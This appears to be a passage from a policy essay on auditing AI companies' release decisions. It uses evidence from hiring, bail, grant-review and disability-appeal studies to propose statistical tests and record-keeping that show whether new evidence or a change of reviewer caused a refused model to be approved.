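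Comparing teams' average outcomes can also mislead. Suppose an executive clears every appeal with less than a 1% chance of danger, and one team's successful appeals mostly carry a 0.1% risk while another's mostly carry a 0.8% risk. The second team's releases will go wrong about eight times as often, which could look like favouritism towards that team even though the executive applied the same limit to both. Comparing cases close to the limit is fairest, but those cases are hard to identify afterwards.

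The test also needs many cases when harm is rare. If a company overrules 20 refusals and none of the releases proves dangerous, the true share of dangerous releases could still be as high as 14%. The company would need about 300 such releases, none of them dangerous, to be reasonably confident that the share was below 1%.

### Managers who overrode a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) had enough cases to try an outcome test. They studied 15 companies that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. The companies had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they liked.

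In their model, a manager values an applicant at (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*, where *a* is what the applicant is worth to the company, *b* is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a misleadingly good interview, and *k* is the weight the manager gives *b*. Well-informed managers will often hire against the test because they know something about *a* that it missed, but so will managers with a high *k*. The two can therefore be told apart by the quality of the people they hire, but not by how often they hire against the test.

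The researchers measured quality by how long workers stayed. This mattered to the companies because they paid workers through several weeks of initial training, and the median worker left after 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. The exception rate was this count divided by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool of applicants. It averaged 22% across the 445 managers. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6% less time, even compared with colleagues at the same location who had similar applicants.

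Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that the managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. They had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers.

The third premise is the weakest, because the data did not include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined an offer would appear to have made an exception. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this was less likely to happen.

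They also followed applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate was imprecise. The gap was clearer when reds had been hired first, with passed-over greens staying about 14% longer than the reds and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. If the managers had known better than the test, the people they chose first should have stayed longer.

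This is good evidence that these managers overrode the test too often, but it doesn't show that executives should never overrule a safety test. The job was simple, and the outcome was known within months. The test's designers had also matched applicants' answers to later performance, whereas nobody has matched a large set of biology scores to later biological attacks.

### Judges who overrode an algorithm

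The average result can also hide people who overrule well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found such people among bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and the judges could override it for any reason.

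By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. The first premise is therefore much more likely to hold here than it would be for an AI company. The 62 judges heard 37,855 cases. They overrode the algorithm in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

Angelova and colleagues used the fixed-number comparison. For each judge, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the city had released the same share of defendants as the judge did, but in order of the algorithm's scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in being more lenient would match it exactly on this measure.

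About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and on average their discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen the same number of defendants at random, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. The misconduct rate among the defendants they released was 15.9%, and the researchers estimated that it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone.

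The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They did not override it significantly more or less often than the rest, and their experience and politics were similar to those of the rest. Former police officers were less likely to be among them. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, which the algorithm did not consider, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

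The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable fall in misconduct. An AI executive might likewise become too strict after a widely reported accident, although the accident is sometimes real evidence of risk. The break-in at Hugging Face involved OpenAI's own models, so it was far more relevant to OpenAI's next release than one defendant's crime is to another defendant's case.

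These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. Executives who read a short summary of a safety file may be in a similar position. Their overrulings could be poor on average even if a few executives regularly spot what the specialists missed. Results from the first half of each judge's cases predicted results in the second half fairly well, so this kind of skill can persist. To find it, a company would have to track each executive's overrulings separately, and few executives will ever overrule enough releases for their record to show it.

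### The missing record of refused cases

The bail study had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if the judges had released them. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which cases have an observed outcome, or "label". Similarly, a company that refuses to release a model has no record of whether the model would have caused harm.

Ignoring the missing cases can badly distort the answer. Competent reviewers refuse the riskier proposals, so the released ones are safer on average than the whole group. Assuming the best and then the worst about every missing case avoids this bias, but the resulting range may be too wide to be useful. When Angelova and colleagues tried this, they could only place the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm between 0% and 98%.

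The researchers solved the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and the behavior of those defendants showed how the people detained by stricter judges would probably have behaved if released.

A small example shows how this could work for product launches. Suppose a company assigns proposals to three reviewers at random:

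| Reviewer | Share released | Harmful share of releases |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 3% |
| Middling | 80% | 4% |
| Lenient | 90% | 5% |

The harmful share of released proposals rises by one percentage point for every ten points of leniency, so it would probably be about 6% for a reviewer who released everything. This means that about 6 of every 100 proposals are harmful. The lenient reviewer releases 90 of the 100, of which 4.5 are harmful, so about 1.5 of the 10 refused proposals are harmful and 8.5 are false alarms. The company made this estimate without releasing anything its reviewers refused.

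The estimate depends on extending a straight line to 100%. If the last few proposals are much worse than the rest, the line will be too low. The method is more reliable when at least one reviewer already releases nearly everything in some category, because the line then only has to be extended a short distance.

### Reviewers who are both better informed and biased

Research funding offers another way to recover missing outcomes. Committees of scientists score grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds them almost entirely in order of score. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013) studied nearly 100,000 applications. Many applicants had almost finished the research they proposed, so they published it whether or not they got the money. Li matched the titles of applications to later papers by the same scientists and used citations to measure quality.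 She counted only papers that appeared too soon for the grant to have affected them.

She wanted to know whether reviewers judged applications in their own field differently. In her model, a reviewer without a personal interest recommends an application if its expected quality is above some standard *U*. For an application close to the reviewer's own work, the standard falls to *U* − *B*, where *B* is the reviewer's bias, but the reviewer also judges quality more accurately. The two effects can be told apart because bias helps every applicant in the field, while expertise helps the strong ones and hurts the weak ones.

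Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of closeness with that of quality. She therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members had more influence than temporary ones, though the two groups were similarly qualified.

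Each additional permanent member close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter-standard-deviation improvement in quality. But the committees were also better at recognising good work by these applicants, with a correlation more than 50% higher. In her 2013 draft, Li estimated that ignoring these relationships would lower the quality of funded research by 2% to 3%. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concluded more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

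A small gain in average quality may not justify the bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reported Li's own concern that a clubby field could discourage newcomers, an effect that citations to funded work would not reveal.

For AI companies, her results are an argument against excluding the engineers who built a model from its safety review. These engineers may know about a weakness that no test covers, but they also want to see the model released, so they should probably advise without deciding. In Li's model, if the reviewer's bias *B* is above a certain level, the committee learns nothing from even an expert's recommendation, because it expects the reviewer to recommend nearly everything. Engineers who never advise against a release may be that biased.

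### Which remedies could work for AI models

The studies dealt with missing outcomes in three ways, and a limited trial is a fourth. These methods suit ordinary product launches much better than frontier models.

| Remedy | Ordinary product launches | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Compare lenient and strict reviewers | Works if the company assigns hundreds of cases at random | Too few models, and the same people usually review them all |
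| Follow refused cases that went ahead later | Works, though the company may have improved them first | Possible after a staged release |
| Find the same work elsewhere | Works if a competitor launches a similar feature | A rival's model gives rough evidence, but its safeguards and users differ |
| Run a limited trial | Works for common faults that the company can reverse | Can reveal common faults but not rare misuse |

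A company could run a good trial by choosing some refused features at random and offering each to a small group of volunteers. Random choice matters because a manager who picks the features will pick the ones most likely to succeed. The company should leave out any feature that could seriously injure someone, so the results would apply only to refused features with milder risks.

Small trials reveal little about the risk of catastrophic misuse. If one user in a million would try to build a weapon with a model, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of including such a person. Trials with vetted customers are even less informative, because vetting is meant to keep attackers out. Nobody should release a model that may be dangerous just to complete a data set.

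For frontier models, companies will probably have to test smaller predictions. If specialists object that outsiders will break a safeguard within a month, and executives overrule them, the company can check after a month. Fifty such predictions would give a usable record of whose judgment was better, even if none of the models ever caused a disaster. The record would still be weak evidence about the most serious risks, because a broken safeguard may be only one of many steps toward them.

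### Bias that passes through two stages

A company that tests only its final reviewers can miss bias that began earlier. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, followed more than 200,000 allegations of child maltreatment through two stages. Hotline staff decided which calls to investigate, and investigators then influenced which children went into foster care. Both groups received cases almost at random, so the researchers could compare strict and lenient staff at each stage.

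Calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Hotline staff accounted for up to 19% of this disparity and investigators for the rest, so the second stage added to the bias of the first. The disparity was concentrated among children who did face future maltreatment. The agency may therefore have harmed white children by leaving some of them in dangerous homes.

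A later stage of review can compound an earlier bias or cancel it. Suppose an AI company's research team and its flagship product team submit equally risky proposals. Screeners send 50% of the research team's proposals to specialists but only 40% of the flagship team's. The specialists share this bias, refusing 50% of the research proposals they receive and 40% of the flagship ones. The company therefore refuses 25% of all research proposals and 16% of all flagship ones. The research team's rate is 1.25 times the flagship team's at each stage, but its overall refusal rate is about 1.56 times as high.

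If the specialists instead refused 40% of the research proposals they saw and 50% of the flagship ones, the company would refuse 20% of each overall. The totals would look fair, but an auditor who examined only the specialists might accuse them of bias against the flagship team. The specialists might still be judging correctly, because screeners who are lenient toward the flagship team send up only its most worrying proposals, and those could well deserve refusal more often.

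Correcting one stage alone can make the result worse. If the company got its screeners to send up 45% of both teams' proposals but the specialists kept their old habits, the company would refuse 18% of the research proposals and 22.5% of the flagship ones. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, a follow-up study by Baron, Doyle and colleagues, found that discrimination at the hotline meaningfully affected policies that use algorithmic recommendations to remove the total disparity in foster care placements.

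### Commercial pressure and shorter tests

Commercial pressure can bias a release decision before anyone overrules anything, by reducing the time for tests. The best-known accounts are about OpenAI.

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that members of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. According to its anonymous sources, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its preparedness team said that one week had been enough to complete the tests, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach.

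The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers days for work that had once taken months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which was about to launch, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The article also criticised OpenAI for testing earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released.

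OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said the versions it tested were basically identical to the ones it launched.

The efficiency argument has some merit, because time spent is a poor measure of what testers learn. Suppose manual testing has a 10% chance each week of finding a particular danger. Six months of testing would find it 94% of the time. If automation made the work five times as fast, one week would find it 41% of the time. For one week to match six months, automation would have to make testing 26 times as fast. That is plausible for running a quiz, but not for a trial in which people need weeks to learn a laboratory technique.

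Neither article reported that executives had overruled testers who recommended against a release. An outcome test of overruling could not detect this kind of pressure, because the specialists may have sincerely approved models they had little time to study. GPT-4o is not known to have caused the kind of catastrophe these tests were meant to detect, but a single release is weak evidence that a week of testing was enough.

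A more telling check is how a company responds when it has less evidence. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, shorter tests should lead to more holds or stronger safeguards, because testers can rule out less. If tests get shorter and the company approves releases just as easily, it has probably moved the burden of proof towards those who want to stop a release, perhaps without formally changing its rules.

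Much of the public evidence from 2026 is about releases that OpenAI delayed or withheld. It held back GPT-6 Astra in August and refused to release GPT-6.1 in September, so it does not always put launch dates first. These cases are little help in judging the models it released on time. OpenAI disputes a *Financial Times* report that it had disbanded its preparedness team. The disbanding would matter more if it had left fewer people to do the tests.

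Pressure can also come from the consequences a decision has for the person who makes it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions. A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone can share the blame if the release goes wrong. An AI executive who overrules a written refusal has no such recommendation to point to, so anyone who wants a launch has a reason to keep the refusal out of the file, as a Google manager allegedly did with Bard.

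### Signs of bias and their innocent explanations

Outsiders and employees can look for patterns in a company's decisions even when they cannot run an outcome test. Each of these has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The company reopens only refusals | Refused teams appeal, and monitoring after launch takes care of mistaken approvals | Give a second panel a random sample of approvals |
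| Reversals cluster just before launch dates | Teams finish safeguards and tests to meet the date | See whether the new safeguards or results came before the approval |
| Executives overrule refusals of flagship products most often | Those products bring larger benefits and have more money for safeguards | Compare the residual risk the company accepted for each product |
| Reviewers who often refuse lose their positions | Terms end and companies reorganise | Compare how long reviewers who often approve keep theirs |
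| Tests get shorter as models get more capable | Automation has made them faster | Check how many past problems testers found only after the first week |

Timing is the easiest sign of bias to misread. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that bail judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. A shift in decisions before a launch is harder to interpret than one before an election, because engineers work towards the launch date and the model may be safer by then.

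Suppose 12 of a company's 20 reversals come in the last two weeks before a launch. If 60% of all its review decisions also come in those two weeks, that is the expected share. If only 20% do, the clustering deserves a closer look, especially if the reviewers had no new tests or safeguards to consider. A better check is possible when a launch slips by a month for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of computing power. Reviewers who were about to approve the model because it was ready should still approve it, while those who were giving in to the deadline may go back to asking for more tests.

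## Better information: showing that new evidence caused the reversal

A company that approves a release it once refused will usually say, often truthfully, that it learned something in between. The new evidence may still not have caused the reversal, because the second reviewer might have approved the release without it, or the first reviewer might have refused the release even with it.

New evidence fully explains a reversal only if two statements are true, both about decisions that nobody actually made:

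1. The second reviewer would have upheld the refusal on the old file.
2. The first reviewer would have approved the release on the new file.

Each statement can be true without the other, so there are four possibilities:

| | First reviewer would approve the new file | First reviewer would refuse the new file |
|---|---|---|
| **Second reviewer would refuse the old file** | New evidence caused the reversal | It took both new evidence and a new reviewer |
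| **Second reviewer would approve the old file** | Either change would have been enough | The new reviewer caused the reversal |

Sometimes the same group makes both decisions, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The "second reviewer" is then that group at a later date, when its standards and pressures may have changed.

Even when both statements are true, the new evidence may be bad. Both reviewers could believe a misleading report, and only the later record of harm would show the mistake.

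### The two-by-two test

No company can replay a past decision, but it can give both versions of a file to both kinds of reviewer. Suppose it takes 100 refused cases and keeps two files on each, one with the evidence at the time of the refusal and one with everything that arrived later. It gives both files to people from the first panel's pool and from the second's. Nobody reads the same case twice or knows what anyone else decided. They approve these shares:

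| | Old file | New file | Effect of new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Second panel | 25% | 55% | 30 points |
| Effect of changing the panel | 15 points | 15 points | |

Approvals rise by 45 points from the top left to the bottom right. New evidence accounts for 30 of them and the change of panel for 15.

The first panel approves 10% of the cases it originally refused because its members are now different people from the same pool, and some of them disagree with their colleagues by chance. If the company used the original refusals instead, the top-left figure would be 0%, and the company would wrongly credit another 10 points to the evidence or the panel.

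The 15 points do not show that the second panel is biased, because its members may accept more risk, know more about the subject, or feel more pressure to approve. The test separates the effect of new evidence from the effect of the reviewers, but it does not distinguish among these explanations.

The two effects may not simply add together. Suppose the second panel approves 70% of the new files instead of 55%. New evidence then raises approval by 30 points with the first panel and 45 with the second. Of the total rise of 60 points, 30 come from changing the evidence alone and 15 from changing the panel alone. The remaining 15 appear only when both change, which statisticians call an interaction. This may happen because the second panel has the expertise to understand a new test that the first could not interpret, or because it already wanted to approve and used the new evidence as an excuse.

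The averages also don't determine how many individual reversals meet both conditions. Suppose that in the original table new evidence never turns an approval into a refusal, and that the second panel approves everything the first would approve on the same file. The second panel approves 25 old files and the first panel approves 40 new ones. If all 25 of those cases are among the 40, only 15 reversals meet both conditions, but if just 10 are, 30 do. To find out, the company has to compare the verdicts case by case.

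### The Bellmon review of disability appeals

The US Social Security Administration ran a large test of this kind. State agencies decide who qualifies for federal disability benefits, and an applicant they refuse twice can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. By 1980 judges were approving 58% of the cases that reached them, up from 47% three years earlier. Congress wanted to know why and ordered a review in a law called the Bellmon amendment.

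*The Bellmon Report* (1982), by the Social Security Administration, describes how the agency took 3,600 recent decisions by judges across the country. Staff sealed each decision in an envelope, and two groups then decided the cases again without knowing what the judge had decided. The first group was the agency's own examiners and doctors, who applied the detailed manual that state agencies must follow. The second was the Appeals Council, which reviews judges' decisions and applies the same rules as the judges.

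The judges had approved 64% of the cases, while the Appeals Council approved 48% and the examiners approved 13%. All three groups had essentially the same evidence, although only the judges had met the applicants.

Part of the gap came from the rules. Judges approved 28% of all the cases on one of three grounds: that the applicant could not manage even sedentary work, was in severe pain, or had a mental disorder as well as a serious physical condition. The manual did not provide for the first two, and the examiners approved 0.4% of cases on any of the three. But abolishing these grounds might not have closed the gap, because an informal study suggested that judges could have approved most of the "sedentary" cases for other reasons.

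The rules do not explain why the Appeals Council and the judges disagreed. The Council refused 37% of the cases that judges had approved and approved 21% of those they had refused. Out of every 100 cases, it therefore reversed about 24 approvals and 8 refusals. If the Council and the judges were interchangeable, those two numbers would be roughly equal, so the Council was either stricter or missed something by not meeting the applicants.

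To measure the effect of evidence, the agency took about 1,000 of the cases and removed everything that came from the applicant's appearance at the hearing. It kept the testimony of expert witnesses. A sample of 48 judges decided these edited files and approved 46%, while the original judges had approved 63%. The agency then removed all the evidence that had arrived since the state agency's last refusal and gave the files to another 48 judges, who approved 31%. The examiners also decided these cases with and without the later evidence, which completes a two-by-two table:

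| | File at the last refusal | File with later evidence | Effect of later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners using the state agencies' rules | 12% | 15% | 3 points |
| Judges | 31% | 46% | 15 points |
| Effect of changing the reviewer | 19 points | 31 points | |

The rise from 12% to 46% is 34 points. Later evidence alone accounts for 3 of them, the change of reviewer for 19, and the interaction between the two for 12. Even if the whole interaction is attributed to the evidence, it explains 15 points, less than half of the rise. The examiners' 3 points are more striking because their fuller file could include recordings of the hearing, while the judges had only an edited transcript.

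The agency thought that judges gave more weight to the opinion of an applicant's own doctor. State agencies relied on government doctors, who drew their own conclusions from the medical findings. A letter from a family doctor could therefore change a judge's decision and leave an examiner's unchanged, which would explain the interaction.

### How far to trust the result

The judges in the experiment knew that their decisions would not affect anyone's benefits, which may have made them stricter or more lenient. The agency called this a possible "study effect". It is a serious problem for the fall from 63% to 46%, which compares real decisions with experimental ones, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 17-point difference came from meeting the applicant. It matters less for the fall from 46% to 31%, because both groups of judges were in the experiment.

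A check supports the second comparison. In a fifth of the cases, no later evidence had arrived, so both groups of judges read the same file. One group approved 40% and the other 36%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Where the only later evidence was medical, judges who saw it approved 49% of the cases, and judges who didn't approved 29%. Later evidence about the applicant's work history made no measurable difference.

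However, the experiment did not show whether refusals were reversed because the evidence was better or because the applicant's health had worsened. Almost all the later medical evidence was about a condition the applicant had already reported. Some of it documented that condition more fully, and some may have shown that it had worsened since the refusal. An AI company faces the same problem when it retrains a model and retests it at the same time.

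### Why judges still reverse refusals

The agency planned to give every decision-maker a single set of standards. Fifteen years later, GAO's *Social Security Disability* (1997), a report by Congress's audit office, found that judges were still reversing two-thirds of the refusals that applicants appealed. It attributed this to the different standards and procedures that judges used to assess what applicants could still do. Government Executive's *GAO* (2004) reported that the agency had largely abandoned a programme, begun in 1994, to make the two levels more consistent and study why they differed.

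Judges can also reverse more refusals without changing their own behaviour. In the late 1970s the state agencies became stricter, and the share of their own refusals that they overturned fell from about a third in 1975 to 15% in 1980. If the judges kept approving the same kinds of cases, more of the people the agencies refused would have won on appeal. The agency found this plausible but could not prove it. An AI company that tightens its first screen should expect more reversals, even if its executives are no keener to release than before.

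New evidence still matters. *Statement of Carolyn Colvin*, her testimony for the agency, says that applicants and their representatives frequently introduce it on appeal, often at the hearing itself. It is harder to tell whether the first reviewers would have approved these cases if they had seen a better file.

Some applicants who win on appeal would probably have been approved at the first stage if the reviewers had had better information. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2022), in *Legal Representation in Disability Claims*, studied people who had a legal representative from the start. Lawyers choose promising cases, which would have made a direct comparison with other applicants misleading, so the researchers used differences across places and periods in disability law firms' share of the separate market for appeals. They estimated that, for applicants who might or might not have found a representative,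 early representation raised the chance of an award at the first stage by 23 percentage points. It made no detectable difference to how many won in the end. The additional people approved at the first stage would otherwise have won only on appeal, so they got their benefits sooner.

This seems to conflict with the Bellmon review, in which later evidence barely changed the examiners' minds. But the two studies are decades apart, and the evidence was prepared for different reviewers. The Bellmon examiners received evidence that applicants had gathered for a judge, whereas a representative at the first stage can prepare the case to fit the state agency's own rules. New evidence may change a first reviewer's mind only if it bears on the question that reviewer has to decide.

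The Social Security Administration also lets the first stage reconsider a case with a new file, through a procedure called informal remand. When a refusal looks likely to be reversed on appeal, staff can send the case back to the office that issued it. The agency's instructions, in *Disability Determination Services (DDS) Action upon Receipt of Informal Remand (IR) Cases* (2008), require an examiner who took no part in the earlier refusals. An approval at this point suggests that the first stage could have reached the same result as the judge. But because staff select cases in which a reversal looks likely, the approval rate is weak evidence about appeals in general.

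### Records an AI company would need

An AI company can check whether new evidence caused a reversal only if it has kept the original model and the records of its review. The company should store the exact snapshot that reviewers refused, along with its system prompt, safeguards, software tools and test results. It could then run both the original tests and any new ones on the old and new versions.

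Suppose the old test drew dangerous help from the refused snapshot in 30% of attempts, and a new test draws it from the retrained model in only 6%. The company says that retraining has fixed the problem. It then runs the two missing combinations:

| | Refused snapshot | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Old test | 30% | 20% |
| New test | 10% | 6% |

Retraining lowers the rate by 10 points on the old test and 4 on the new one, while switching tests lowers it by 20 points for the old snapshot and 14 for the new model. Most of the improvement therefore came from the change of test. The new test might be more realistic or just easier, and the reviewers should decide which before they treat the lower score as an improvement in the model. There is a similar gap in the evidence on Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research advised against an early snapshot, and Anthropic reported no repeat of Apollo's tests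 on the final version.

Rerunning tests has limits. Developers who know the original questions may train the model to answer those and little else, so the company should hold some back. A low score on a capability test can also mean only that the model now refuses, and it may still answer someone who knows how to get around the refusal. OpenAI stopped repeating capability tests on the protected model to prove that safeguards work, calling this a "flawed approach", and now assesses each safeguard separately. If new safeguards are the reason for the reversal, the company needs to attack them as a determined user would.

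The first reviewers should write down their verdict, their reasons and their estimate of the risk, and the company should date and seal this record. Otherwise somebody could later soften the refusal, as a Google manager allegedly did with Bard. The reasons matter because reviewers can reach the same verdict on different grounds. In the Bellmon review, judges approved some applicants because their condition met a published list of disabling impairments. The Appeals Council agreed that this was the right basis in only 41% of those cases. Two AI panels could refuse the same model, one because it helps with hacking and the other because it deceives its users. New evidence about hacking should persuade only the first panel to reverse its verdict.

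When they refuse a release, the reviewers should also state what evidence would lift the hold. Somebody should be able to check the condition, as with "an outside team fails to get working attack code in 200 hours." "Better safeguards" is too vague, because almost any change would satisfy it. The reviewers will not foresee every useful result, so a company should be free to act on unexpected evidence. It should then record that the evidence was unplanned, since people who want to release a model can always find something encouraging after the fact.

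The second panel should read a random sample of approvals mixed in with the refusals, without knowing which is which. The Social Security Administration did this in its original experiment but then stopped. Its permanent review began with approvals by the judges who approved most often, because the Appeals Council had agreed with only 52% of their approvals, compared with about 70% for other judges. The agency left refusals out because refused applicants could appeal. A review of approvals alone can only make decisions stricter. The judges' association challenged the programme in *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (Green, 1984). The agency moved to random samples in 1984 but still drew them only from approvals, and GAO's *Social Security* (1989) found that these reviews did not measure the overall accuracy of judges' decisions. AI companies tend to have the opposite gap, because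 their second panels mostly see refusals.

Finally, the company should record who asked for the reconsideration, when, and what reason they gave. A request from the testers who found the original problem means something different from one made by a sales director a week before launch. The company should also record failed requests, because if a product team succeeds on its fifth request, persistence or chance may explain the approval better than the evidence submitted with that request.

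### Doing this with very few releases

The Bellmon review strained even a large agency. The agency had planned to use 4,800 cases but cut the number to 3,600 because its offices were too busy, and the Appeals Council had enough staff to decide only 2,183 of them. An AI company could run a similar review for ordinary product launches, but not for frontier models.

Small samples make the results very uncertain. With 20 separate cases in each of the four cells of the first two-by-two table, the estimate of a 30-point effect for the first panel would have a standard error of about 13 points. The standard error for the interaction would be about 20 points, so the company could easily mistake chance for an interaction or miss a real one. Even with 200 cases in each cell, the standard error for the interaction would be about 6 points.

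For a single major release, a company can learn more from each reviewer by asking for a probability as well as a verdict. Suppose it refuses any release with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. The first panel reads the old file and puts the risk at 3%. The second panel reads the same file before seeing the new evidence and puts the risk at 2%. Both panels then read the new file, and their estimates fall to 0.7% and 0.6% respectively. This is reasonably good evidence that the new information caused the reversal. If the second panel had put the risk at 0.8% on the old file, it would have approved the release without the new evidence.

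This version adds only two readings to the normal process, because the second panel also reads the old file and the first panel also reads the new one. The first panel can do its extra reading after the company has made its decision, so it need not delay a launch. The second panel has to read the old file before the new one, because reviewers can't forget evidence they have seen. For example, a reviewer who received the original Fable 5 file today would already know that Fable 5 was suspended and then returned.

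The simpler version also has weaknesses. People who have just refused a release may not want to contradict themselves an hour later, or they may assume the company expects new evidence to change their minds. Four estimates also cannot show how much the panels would vary by chance. Asking each panel member to answer separately would at least show how much the members disagree.

Secrecy is a harder problem than cost. A complete file might explain how to attack a real system or get around a safeguard, and a company cannot publish that. Somebody could also steal a stored copy of a refused model, so the company would have to guard it as carefully as a model in use. Executives may worry that a frank written refusal will appear in a lawsuit if the release goes wrong. They could respond by asking reviewers to write less, which would make the record less useful.

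A company could deal with much of this by giving the sealed records to an outside auditor. The auditor would check the dates and whether the new evidence met the conditions set in advance, then publish the findings without the technical details. The public would still have to trust the auditor, but would no longer depend entirely on the company's account of why it reversed its decision.

### What companies disclose now

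In system cards, companies usually explain why they approved a model but rarely include the earlier refusal. A reader who sees only the final evidence cannot tell whether the second reviewer would have approved the model without it. The Claude Opus 4 card was unusually informative because Anthropic published Apollo's advice and described what it had changed since.

If OpenAI keeps its promise to document the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, it should already have much of what the record needs from the first reviewers for its major releases. The promise does not cover leadership's reasons for rejecting the group's advice. OpenAI can also redact the reasons it publishes for deploying a model, to protect safety or intellectual property.

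Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI already records what would undermine its case for an approval. It does not promise to record what would reverse a refusal, although one more sentence in the framework could add that commitment.

Outsiders have a better chance of noticing when a standard changes. OpenAI says it will publish material changes to the governance framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* argued that without such change logs, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible revision from a weaker commitment. But a change log does not cover how reviewers apply a rule. A panel could become more willing to accept thin evidence while the published text stayed the same.

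Anthropic's Risk Reports go further in one respect, because the company has to look back at some of its decisions to use risky models internally. These reviews could describe how the evidence changed, but they cover approvals rather than reversals, and the people who made the decisions write the explanations.

The law adds some pressure to keep these promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although the SaferAI researchers noted that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Developers that sign the European code of practice must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may see more than the public does. But OpenAI describes its duties in California and Europe as covering the risks of models that it deploys or, in some cases, uses internally. As described, those duties do not require it to keep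 a refused snapshot, show the old file to a second panel, or say who asked for another decision.
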